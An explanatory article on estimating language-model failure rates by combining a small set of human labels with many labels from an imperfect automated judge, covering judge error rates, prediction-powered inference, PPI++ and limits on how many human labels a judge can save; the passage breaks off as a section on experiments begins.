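# Estimating AI failure rates from a few human labels and many labels from an imperfect automated judge

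## Failure rates, human labels and automated judges

People who test language models often want to know the failure rate, θ, which is the share of a model's outputs that are bad in some defined way, such as a wrong answer, a leaked password or help with a crime. A careful person can read an output and decide whether it is a failure, but this takes time and money, and a budget may cover only a few hundred outputs. An automated judge, which may be a second language model or a smaller classifier, can label tens of thousands for very little money, but it makes mistakes. Statistical methods can combine the two kinds of label so that the judge's mistakes do not bias the estimate. How much the judge's labels then help depends on how common failures are and which mistakes the judge makes.

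### The set-up

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the problem its standard form. Every output in a pool has a human label, 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable output, and θ is the average human label over the whole pool. The automated labeller, or judge, also assigns each output a 1 or 0. The evaluator has two random samples from the pool: a labelled set of n outputs with both labels, and a much larger judged set of N outputs with only the judge's label. For example, the main comparison in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses n = 100 and N = 10,000.

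θ means nothing until the evaluator has fixed the pool and the rule for counting. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far the counting rule can move it. Suppose a model fails on 1% of single attempts at a prompt. If the evaluator samples 392 outputs and counts the prompt as failed when any one of them fails, the rate becomes 98%. The choice of inputs matters as well. In one published set of "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten filed under political activities and found only one that would clearly break the provider's policy if the model complied.

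The set-up also treats the human label as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that reviewers agree or that a protocol fixed in advance settles their disagreements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when reviewers err, the judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the reviewers rather than with the facts.

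### Human labels alone

The simplest estimate ignores the judge. If reviewers find k failures among n randomly drawn outputs, the estimate of θ is k/n. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn equals θ. Its variance is

Var(k/n) = θ(1 − θ)/n,

and the square root of the variance, the standard error, gives the typical distance between estimate and truth. This is the baseline that any use of a judge has to beat.

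With n = 300 human labels and a failure rate of θ = 20%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, about a ninth of the rate. At θ = 1% it falls to 0.57 points, but that is more than half the rate. To estimate the 1% rate with the same relative precision as the 20% rate, the evaluator would need 7,425 human labels.

The textbook 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, with k/n replacing the unknown θ in the standard error. Its coverage is how often the interval contains the true rate over repeated sampling. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history from Statistics Canada, credits Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work with showing that for large enough samples, the frequency of errors stays within a preset limit regardless of the population's properties.

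"Large enough" is a real condition when failures are rare. Suppose that the true rate is 1% and that an evaluator could repeat the exercise of labelling 300 outputs 10,000 times. The binomial distribution gives these expected counts:

| Failures found in 300 | Samples out of 10,000 | Textbook 95% interval | Contains 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 0% to 0% | No |
| 1 | 1,486 | 0% to 0.99% | No |
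| 2 to 8 | 7,988 | Varies | Yes |
| 9 or more | 36 | Begins above 1% | No |

The intervals are advertised as containing the true failure rate 95% of the time, but they contain it 80% of the time. Nearly all the misses are on the unsafe side, where the whole interval is below the true rate.

Someone deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know how high θ could be, so a one-sided upper bound is the better tool. A 95% upper bound is calculated from the sample by a method that gives a value at least as large as θ in at least 95% of repeated samples. With 3 failures in 300, the exact binomial bound is about 2.6%, because a model with a true failure rate of 2.6% would produce three or fewer failures in only about 5% of samples. Feng and colleagues frame the same question as a test, which assumes that the failure rate is at or above some tolerance and certifies the model only if results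 this good would rarely occur under that assumption. A model with 3 failures in 300 would be certified against a 3% tolerance but not a 2% one. Bounds of this kind still work when reviewers find no failures, whereas the textbook interval then has zero width.

### The judge's two kinds of error

A judge can miss a failure or raise a false alarm over an acceptable output. Consider an invented judge, Judge A, and a pool of 10,000 outputs of which 2,000 are failures:

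| | Judge A flags | Judge A passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, s, is the share of true failures that the judge flags, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 0.8. The miss rate is 1 − s, or 0.2. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge flags, here 400 of 8,000, or 0.05. Medical writing more often gives specificity, which is 1 − f, or 0.95. Each of these rates uses one row of the table. Precision, which uses a column, is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%.

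Precision and sensitivity are easy to confuse. The confusion does little harm when the failure rate is high, and in this example the two happen to be equal, but they diverge when failures are rare. The next table keeps Judge A's error rates fixed and lowers the true failure rate to 1%. It also adds Judge B, which never raises a false alarm but catches only a fifth of failures (s = 0.2, f = 0).

| Per 10,000 outputs | Judge A, θ = 20% | Judge A, θ = 1% | Judge B, θ = 1% |
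|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Failures flagged | 1,600 | 80 | 20 |
| Failures missed | 400 | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 | 0 |
| Flag rate | 20% | 5.75% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 80% | 14% | 100% |
| Share of labels correct | 92% | 94.9% | 99.2% |

At a true failure rate of 1%, six out of seven of Judge A's flags are false alarms, even though the judge is unchanged. The bottom row shows why a judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. Judge B labels 99.2% of outputs correctly but misses four out of five failures, and a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 99%.

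### Why raw judge counts mislead

The flag rate, p, is the share of all outputs that the judge flags. Flags come from failures caught and from acceptable outputs wrongly flagged, so

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Counting flags therefore estimates p, and p is generally some other number than θ. Subtracting θ from both sides gives the size of the mistake:

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ.

The first term is the false alarms and the second is the misses, each as a share of all outputs. They cancel exactly when θ = f/(f + 1 − s). For Judge A this is 0.05/0.25, or 20%, which is the only reason the first column of the table is correct. Lee and colleagues derive the same crossing point and give the example of a judge that misses 30% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its flag rate is correct when the failure rate is 25%, too high when the failure rate is lower, and too low when it is higher.

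When a model rarely fails, a judge has few failures to miss and many acceptable outputs to flag by mistake. As θ approaches zero, p approaches f, so Judge A would flag 5% of a flawless model's outputs. Its flag rate also barely changes when a model improves. If a developer halves the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, Judge A's flag rate falls only from 5.75% to 5.4%. Judge B has no false alarms to offset its misses, so its flag rate is too low whenever the true failure rate is above zero. At a true rate of 1%, it flags 0.2% of outputs, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the true rate is five times as high.

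A judge's errors can also partly cancel in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that matches recommended titles against a shop's catalogue. It made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors shifted the reported rate by only 4 percentage points. The paper cautions that the small net error supports the reported rate but is little evidence that any single label is correct. Even the reported rate is supported only for the model tested, because the formula ties the cancellation to one value of θ. If the same judge is used on another model, its estimate may be well off.

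Comparisons between models can also mislead, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of the outputs of each. The expected flag rates are 60% and 46%. Together, these figures imply that the judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 on the first system, and s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the second. Because the systems fail equally often, the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. They also cite a real case in which earlier researchers found that their judges often flagged Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, an error that was rare on other models.

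Collecting more judge labels does not help with any of this. At a true failure rate of 1%, the 95% interval around Judge A's expected flag rate runs from about 4.3% to 7.2% with 1,000 judged outputs, and from 5.6% to 5.9% with 100,000. The extra labels narrow the interval, but it still excludes the true rate. A simulation in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, shows the same problem with estimates of accuracy. The interval from machine labels alone is narrow and misses the true value, while the interval from human labels alone is wide but centred on it.

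Despite this, people commonly report raw judge counts without a correction or a confidence interval, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). The paper cites a benchmark in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%.

### Where the remedy comes from

The remedy is much older than language models. When survey statisticians have a cheap measurement and an expensive one, they can use double sampling, which takes the cheap measurement on a large first sample and the expensive one on a smaller second sample. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces the method to papers by Neyman in 1938, Cochran in 1939 and Bose in 1943. A 1970 paper by Tenenbein deals with a problem very close to the evaluator's. As *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts, Tenenbein estimated a proportion using a fallible classifier on the large sample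 and an exact one on a subsample, and worked out how big each sample should be for a given cost and precision.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied the idea to language systems in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, and believed they were the first to do so with this technique. They had no language-model judges, so they used automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words that a system's text shares with a reference text. They measured how far these scores disagreed with human ratings of summaries and of answers to questions, and used that disagreement to correct the scores. The resulting estimate had almost no bias, but the method reduced human labelling by only 7–13%, because the scores correlated too weakly with human judgment and the human ratings were themselves noisy.

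The name now in use comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). To estimate an average such as a failure rate, their method takes the mean of the machine's labels over the large set and subtracts the machine's mean error on the human-labelled set. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that this is algebraically identical to the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians published in 1976, and criticizes the newer literature for not fully acknowledging the earlier work. This is slightly unfair to the 2023 paper, which names the difference estimator in its discussion of related work. Angelopoulos and colleagues added a general method that also covers medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and that accepts predictions from any machine-learning system without assumptions about their accuracy.

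## How prediction-powered inference corrects the judge

An evaluator using prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs to know only the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels, not the judge's sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

### The estimate in three steps

Take Judge A from the previous section, which catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of acceptable outputs, and a pool in which 20% of outputs are failures. The evaluator knows none of these figures, but has a judged set of 10,000 outputs and a labelled set of 200. Suppose that the labelled set turns out like this:

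| Labelled set | Judge A flags | Judge A passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 38 | 10 | 48 |
| Acceptable | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

1. Average the judge's labels over the judged set. If Judge A flags 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs, the average is 20%.
2. Measure the judge's mean error on the labelled set. The error on one output is the judge's label minus the human label, which is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 when they agree. Eight false alarms and ten misses add up to −2, and dividing by 200 gives a mean error of −1 percentage point.
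3. Subtract the mean error from the average. The estimate is 20% − (−1%) = 21%.

In symbols, let h be the share of the labelled set that reviewers call failures, p₁ the share of the labelled set that the judge flags, and p₂ the share of the judged set that it flags. The judge's mean error is p₁ − h, here 23% − 24%, and the estimate is

θ̂ = p₂ − (p₁ − h).

Human labels alone would have given 24%, because this labelled set happens to contain more failures than the pool average.

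### Why the judge's errors do not bias it

Write E for the average over all the samples that the evaluator might have drawn. Then

E[p₂] = p and E[p₁ − h] = p − θ,

so E[θ̂] = p − (p − θ) = θ.

The flag rate p cancels, and the argument does not use s or f. If the true failure rate is 1%, Judge A flags 5.75% of outputs on average, and its expected error on the labelled set is 4.75 points. Subtracting the error gives 1%. Even a judge that flagged every output would give an unbiased estimate, since 100% minus an expected error of 99 points is also 1%. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states the same property for the difference estimator used in survey statistics, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) repeats the short proof for surveys in which a model predicts the outcome.

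PPI uses the small sample of human labels to correct the estimate. Researchers often use such a sample instead to check that the judge agrees well with people, then analyse the judge's raw labels as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice and found that good agreement does not prevent false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

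The proof requires the evaluator to choose the outputs for human labelling at random, draw the labelled and judged sets from the same pool, and fix the judge, including its prompt and any threshold, without using the labelled set. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that data can rarely confirm such conditions, so the evaluator has to design the study to meet them. A later section covers what happens when they fail.

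### The variance and the interval

For a single random output, let J be the judge's label and Y the human label. The labelled and judged sets are independent samples, so their contributions to the variance add up:

Var(θ̂) = Var(J)/N + Var(J − Y)/n.

The evaluator can make Var(J)/N as small as they like by collecting more judge labels, but reducing Var(J − Y)/n takes more human labels or a better judge. The human-only estimate has variance Var(Y)/n, so when the judged set is very large, PPI is more precise if the judge's errors vary less from output to output than the human labels do.

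With yes/no labels, both parts follow from the judge's rates. J equals 1 with probability p, so Var(J) = p(1 − p). The error J − Y is +1 or −1 whenever the judge is wrong, so its square averages to the judge's overall error rate, f(1 − θ) + (1 − s)θ. Its mean is p − θ. Therefore

Var(J − Y) = f(1 − θ) + (1 − s)θ − (p − θ)².

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and shows that it is exact at any sample size.

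The evaluator does not know these variances, but can calculate them from the samples. The 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(sample variance of J / N + sample variance of J − Y / n).

In the example, the variance of the judge's labels in the judged set is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the labelled set, the judge is wrong on 18 of 200 outputs with a mean error of −0.01, so the variance of its errors is 18/200 − 0.01² = 0.0899. The prediction-powered interval is 21% ± 4.2 points, or 16.8% to 25.2%, compared with 18.1% to 29.9% from the human labels alone. Like the textbook interval, the prediction-powered interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when the labelled set contains only a few failures or judge errors.

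A bad judge can't bias the estimate, but with plain PPI it can make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. *Direct domain estimation* describes the variance with a poor predictor as approaching that of an estimate made without predictions. This is true of a judge that passes everything, because J is then always 0 and J − Y varies exactly as much as Y. It is too optimistic for a judge that flags outputs by tossing a coin. With θ = 20% and 200 human labels, the 95% half-width (the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval) is 8.9 points with that judge, against 5.5 points for the human labels alone. The coin tosses in the labelled set add noise that a large judged set does not remove.

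### PPI++: choosing how far to rely on the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this weakness by adding a weight. Their version is easiest to understand after rearranging the plain PPI estimate as

θ̂ = h + (p₂ − p₁).

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human-only estimate, h, and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the labelled set and the judged set. In the example, Judge A flags 23% of the labelled set and 20% of the judged set. Since the same judge judged both sets, the gap suggests that failures are overrepresented in the labelled set, so PPI lowers the human estimate by the full 3 points, from 24% to 21%.

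But part of such a gap may come from chance variation in the judge's mistakes, so a full adjustment can be too large. PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a tuning weight, λ:

θ̂(λ) = h + λ(p₂ − p₁).

With λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge's labels, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The expected values of p₁ and p₂ are equal, so the adjustment is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Some versions of PPI average the judge's labels over both sets instead of the judged set alone. This is the same as setting λ to N/(n + N), which is close to 1 when the judged set is large.

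To find the best λ, write out the variance. The human estimate h has variance Var(Y)/n. The gap p₂ − p₁ has variance Var(J)(1/n + 1/N). The two are related because h and p₁ come from the same outputs, and their covariance is −Cov(Y, J)/n. Cov(Y, J) measures how strongly human and judge labels rise and fall together. Combining these gives

Var(θ̂(λ)) = Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, J)/n + λ² Var(J)(1/n + 1/N).

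This is a parabola in λ. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

λ* = Cov(Y, J) / [(1 + n/N) Var(J)].

Putting λ* back into the variance gives

Var(θ̂(λ*)) = Var(Y)/n − Cov(Y, J)² / [n(1 + n/N) Var(J)].

The subtracted quantity is a square divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative. If λ* is known, the variance therefore never exceeds the human-only variance, and it is lower whenever the judge's labels correlate at all with the human ones. In practice the evaluator must estimate λ* from the same data, which weakens the guarantee when there are few human labels.

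Plain PPI (λ = 1) has lower variance than ignoring the judge (λ = 0) only if λ* is above one half, because the parabola has the same value at λ = 0 and λ = 2λ* and is lower between them. Song and colleagues give an equivalent condition for a large judged set: Var(J) must be less than 2 Cov(Y, J).

Chen and colleagues show that for yes/no labels and a very large judged set, the best weight, λ*, equals the judge's precision minus the share of passed outputs that are really failures. This difference is how much higher the chance of failure is for a flagged output than for a passed one. They also prove that with yes/no labels and large samples, no standard estimator can get a lower variance from the same data than PPI++ with the best weight.

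### A worked example

Now compare the three methods for Judge A over repeated sampling, again with θ = 20%, s = 0.8, f = 0.05 and n = 200, but with a judged set so large that its contribution to the variance is negligible. On average, the labelled set contains these counts:

| Labelled set | Judge A flags | Judge A passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Acceptable | 8 | 152 | 160 |
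| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The covariance is the share of outputs that both the reviewer and the judge label as failures, minus the product of their failure rates, which is 32/200 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the best weight is 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. This weight also equals the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among passed outputs, 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

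Each method averages a different quantity over the labelled set. The human-only method averages Y, plain PPI averages J − Y, and PPI++ with this weight averages Y − 0.75J. The variance of each quantity follows from the counts:

| Type of output | Count | Y | J − Y | Y − 0.75J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, flagged | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Failure, missed | 8 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Acceptable, flagged | 8 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
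| Acceptable, passed | 152 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Variance** | | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| **Standard error (points)** | | 2.83 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| **95% half-width (points)** | | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

For the last column, the average of the squares is (32 × 0.0625 + 8 × 1 + 8 × 0.5625)/200 = 0.0725, and subtracting the square of the mean, 0.0025, gives a variance of 0.07. The standard error is the square root of 0.07/200. Most of the improvement comes from using the judge at all. Tuning the weight adds only a little because Judge A is fairly good and 0.75 is close to 1.

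The size of the judged set matters more for plain PPI than for PPI++. With the same judge and the same 200 human labels, the half-widths are:

| Judged outputs (N) | Human labels only | Plain PPI | PPI++ | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 0.375 |
| 400 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.625 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.735 |
| Unlimited | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.75 |

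With only 200 judged outputs, plain PPI gives a worse estimate than using the human labels alone, even though the judge is right 92% of the time. Beyond 10,000 judged outputs, adding more barely reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all of what remains comes from the human-labelled set.

GLIDE's *Standard annotation budget*, a tutorial for a Python library, works through a simulated case with a more biased judge. The true rate of fabricated answers is 10%, and the simulated judge flags about half that. The judge labels all 2,200 conversations and people label 200 of them:

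| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels only | 5.5% | 4.6% to 6.5% |
| Human labels only | 7.5% | 3.8% to 11.2% |
| PPI++ | 8.2% | 5.4% to 11.1% |

The judge's interval is the narrowest and the only one that misses the true rate. GLIDE calculates that the PPI++ estimate is as precise as one from 328 human labels alone. In this sample, that is precise enough to conclude that the true rate is above 5%, which the 200 human labels alone can't establish. This is only one simulated sample, though, and the top of the PPI++ interval is about twice the bottom.

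### What the experiments found

Angelopoulos and colleagues first tested PPI on scientific datasets, without language-model judges. Every item already had a trusted label. They hid most of these labels and used a machine-learning model's predictions in their place, repeating this with 100 random splits for each dataset. Because they knew all the labels, they could check each interval against the right answer. Intervals that treated the predictions as true labels missed the right answer in every application.

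They also counted how many trusted labels each method needed to reject a particular hypothesis at the 95% level, such as the hypothesis that at most 20% of galaxies have spiral arms:

| Subject | Labels needed with PPI | Labels needed without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure and chemical modification | 316 | 799 |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Median gene expression in yeast | 764 | 900 |
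| Share of Amazon rainforest lost | 21 | 35 |
| Income and private health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Age and income | 177 | 282 |

The galaxy and rainforest rows are the most similar to estimating a failure rate, since both involve estimating a proportion. PPI reduced the labels needed by 58% for galaxies and 40% for rainforest. The rainforest result may be unreliable, because 21 labels are very few for an interval based on a bell curve. The reductions for gene expression and health insurance were much smaller, at about 15%.

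Angelopoulos and colleagues also reported two cases in which PPI needed more human labels than the human-only method. When they repeated the rainforest analysis with a linear regression instead of the original, more accurate predictor, PPI needed 40 labels and the human-only method needed 35. When they repeated the protein analysis with only 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 available unlabelled items, PPI needed 869 labels and the human-only method needed 652. The human-only method had needed 799 for the same hypothesis in the main experiment, so these counts are probably rough, but the direction of the difference agrees with the variance formula.

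Plain PPI helps only if the yes/no predictor is accurate enough, and the accuracy needed is higher when positive items are less common. With equal miss and false-alarm rates and a very large unlabelled set, both error rates must be below 25% if half of all items are positive, and below about 10% if 10% are positive.

The weight in PPI++ is meant to prevent such losses. In the PPI++ paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues first tested it on simulated numbers whose true values had a variance of 1. They made predictions by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2, and used 10,000 unlabelled items. The formulas above predict what should happen when the labelled set is much smaller than that:

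| Noise in the predictions | Best λ | Variance of plain PPI relative to human-only | Variance of PPI++ relative to human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

The simulations followed this pattern. PPI++ performed like plain PPI when the noise was low and much like the human-only method when it was high, and it did clearly better than both in between. On the rainforest data, which has 1,596 items, plain PPI did worse than the human-only method once most of the items were in the labelled set and few were left over. PPI++ did better than both. On the galaxy data, which has over 1.3 million images and accurate predictions, plain PPI and PPI++ were practically indistinguishable.

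Chen and colleagues tested the methods with actual language-model judges. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Each comparison had 414 to 494 human verdicts. The researchers used a random 10% of these as the labelled set and repeated the split 1,000 times. In some comparisons, the 90% intervals from raw judge counts never contained the true rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for plain PPI.

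However, a textbook 90% interval from the same 41 to 49 human labels would be only about 23 to 26 points wide. The correction removed the judges' bias, but using the judges did not make the estimate more precise than the human labels alone. The judges were weak at this task. Their s − f, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, compared with 0.75 for Judge A.

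## How many human labels a judge can save

The label-saving factor is how many times as many human labels an estimate would need to be equally precise without the judge. In GLIDE's simulated example, an estimate from 200 human labels plus judge labels was as precise as one from 328 human labels alone, a factor of 1.64. The factor depends mainly on the correlation between human and judge labels, and it has a limit no matter how many judge labels are used.

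### The formula

The variance of a human-only estimate is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the factor equals the human-only variance divided by the PPI++ variance. The previous section gave the PPI++ variance at the best weight in terms of Cov(Y, J). The squared correlation is ρ² = Cov(Y, J)² / [Var(Y) Var(J)], and substituting it gives

Var(θ̂(λ*)) = [Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)].

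The label-saving factor is therefore 1/[1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)], which approaches

1/(1 − ρ²)

as the judged set grows.

For Judge A at a failure rate of 20%, the covariance of 0.12 and the variances of 0.16 from the earlier example give ρ = 0.75 and ρ² = 0.5625. With 200 human labels and 1,000 judged outputs, the estimate is as precise as one from 376 human labels alone. This equivalent number of human labels rises to 446 with 10,000 judged outputs and to 457 with an unlimited number.

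To see why it stops there, split the failure rate by the judge's verdict:

θ = p × (failure rate among flagged outputs) + (1 − p) × (failure rate among passed outputs).

A very large judged set estimates p almost exactly, but it carries no information about the other two rates, because no human has labeled those outputs. The evaluator has to estimate these rates, 80% and 5% for Judge A, from the 200 human labels. The variance of the human labels splits in the same way. The difference between the flagged and passed groups accounts for 0.09 of the total 0.16, and a large judged set eliminates this part. The other 0.07 is variation within the two groups, which the judge's labels can't explain. The share of the variance that the judge explains is ρ², or 0.09/0.16.

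| Correlation ρ | Share of human labels saved (ρ²) | Label-saving factor | Interval width relative to human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.3 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 2.8 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10.3 | 31% |

The share of human labels saved grows with the square of the correlation ρ, so a judge with ρ = 0.5 saves only a quarter of them, and large savings require a correlation close to 1.

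Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a planning rule: the number of human labels needed falls by about ρ². They also solve the problem exactly for a judged set of fixed size. If a human-only study would need m labels, then a study with the judge needs

n = ½ [m − N + √((m − N)² + 4mN(1 − ρ²))].

Suppose an evaluator using Judge A wants the precision that 1,000 human labels alone would give. The rule of thumb gives 438 human labels. The exact formula gives 463 with 10,000 judged outputs and 662 with 1,000 judged outputs.

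### Whether a better method could save more

With yes/no labels, no standard estimator beats PPI++ in large samples (see the previous section). For such labels, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, at any sample size, no unbiased estimator that uses only the labels has lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight.

The proof uses the fact that three numbers, θ, s and f, determine how often each combination of human and judge label occurs. This let Dorner and colleagues apply the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives the lowest variance any unbiased estimator can have, based on how strongly the probabilities of the data depend on the unknown numbers. They calculated how much information each output with both labels provides, and how much each output with only a judge label provides, then added these up over the two samples. The resulting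 minimum variance for an estimate of θ is exactly the PPI++ formula.

The theorem does not cover methods that use the content of the outputs, for example by exploiting how failures cluster in certain topics.

### When the factor cannot exceed two

The paper's best-known result is that if a judge agrees with the human labels on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model under evaluation succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most two.

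Dorner and colleagues prove this with calculus, but there is a shorter route. With yes/no labels, ρ² is a product of two differences:

ρ² = (s − f) × (precision − failure rate among passed outputs).

For Judge A at a failure rate of 20%, ρ² is 0.75 × 0.75. If the judge flags failures more often than it flags acceptable outputs, the first difference is at most 1 and the second is at most the precision, so ρ² can't exceed the precision.

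Now suppose that the judge agrees with people no more often than the model succeeds. Then the judge makes at least as many errors as the model has failures. The judge's errors are its misses plus its false alarms, and the model's failures are the judge's misses plus the failures it catches. Taking the misses away from both sides leaves at least as many false alarms as failures caught. Precision is then at most 50%, and so is ρ². (The requirement of at least 50% agreement deals with judges that are worse than guessing.)

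A judge can come close to this limit. Suppose a model fails on 500 of 10,000 outputs, and a judge catches all 500 but also raises 500 false alarms. The judge agrees with people on 95% of outputs, which equals the model's success rate, and the factor is 1.9. The factor approaches two only as the agreement rate and the success rate both approach 100%.

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit for better judges. If the judge's error rate is at least half the model's failure rate, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of four. More generally, if the ratio of the two rates is at least ε (up to 1), the limit is 2/ε. A tenfold saving therefore requires a judge that is wrong at most one-fifth as often as the model fails. If the model fails 20% of the time, the judge can be wrong on at most 4% of outputs, so Judge A, which is wrong on 8%, is not accurate enough.

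The theorem was meant for the newest and strongest models, which may be better than any available judge. Improvements in judges do not make it obsolete, because it compares the judge with the model under evaluation, and those models improve too. The condition can also hold when the judge is far more capable than the model. At a failure rate of 1%, Judge A is right on 94.9% of outputs, but the model succeeds on 99%, so the limit of two applies. The actual saving is then much smaller, as a later section explains.

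The limit is tighter still if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and the judge marks a model wrong whenever their answers differ. The judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, and the model answers those and another 10% correctly. On the remaining 10%, both give the same wrong answer, so the judge misses every failure. It flags only the 10% that the model got right and the judge got wrong, so every flag is a false alarm. Dorner and colleagues show that in cases like this the factor never exceeds 1.125, and with these numbers it is 1.01. Raw flag counts also rank such models in reverse order. If a newer model answers 95% of the questions correctly, including all of the judge's 80%, the judge flags 15% of its answers instead of 10%.

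### Why agreement is a poor guide

A high rate of agreement with human reviewers guarantees neither a small bias nor a saving.

A judge with 90% agreement disagrees with people on 10% of outputs. Its flag rate is 10 points too high if all the disagreements are false alarms, and 10 points too low if all are misses, which is possible whenever the failure rate is at least 10%. The error can go in opposite directions for two models, so the judge's raw counts can put them in the wrong order unless their true failure rates differ by more than 20 points. Dorner and colleagues note that leading models often differ by only a few points, and that ranking them reliably would then require agreement above 99% for every model.

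A judge can also rank models correctly without high agreement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a simulated judge that was right on only 60% of the questions but made its errors at random preserved the order of the top ten models almost perfectly, because random errors distort every model's score in much the same way. Grading the same models against Llama 3 70B's answers badly scrambled the order, although Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions correctly.

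A judge can agree with people most of the time and still save no human labels. Suppose a judge flags 5% of outputs at random, and the model's failure rate is also 5%. The judge agrees with people 90.5% of the time, and its flag rate is correct on average. But its labels are uncorrelated with the human ones, so the label-saving factor is exactly 1. The evaluator can't make use of the judge being unbiased, because they can only find that out by comparing judge and human labels on the labelled set, which for this judge is as hard as estimating the failure rate directly.

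The gap between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate is more informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that

4θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |s − f|.

The upper limit helps explain the disappointing Chatbot Arena results in the previous section. Even with unlimited judge labels, the factor could have been at most 1.16 for the weakest judge there (s − f = 0.14) and at most 1.85 for the strongest (0.46). In the paper's own experiments on MMLU, the true factor was usually much closer to the lower limit.

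### Experiments on models from 2023 and 2024

To see what savings were possible in practice, Dorner and colleagues took benchmarks that already had correct labels, measured ρ on all the data, and calculated the factor 1/(1 − ρ²). The models are now old, but the experiments show how this factor depends on the gap between judge and model.

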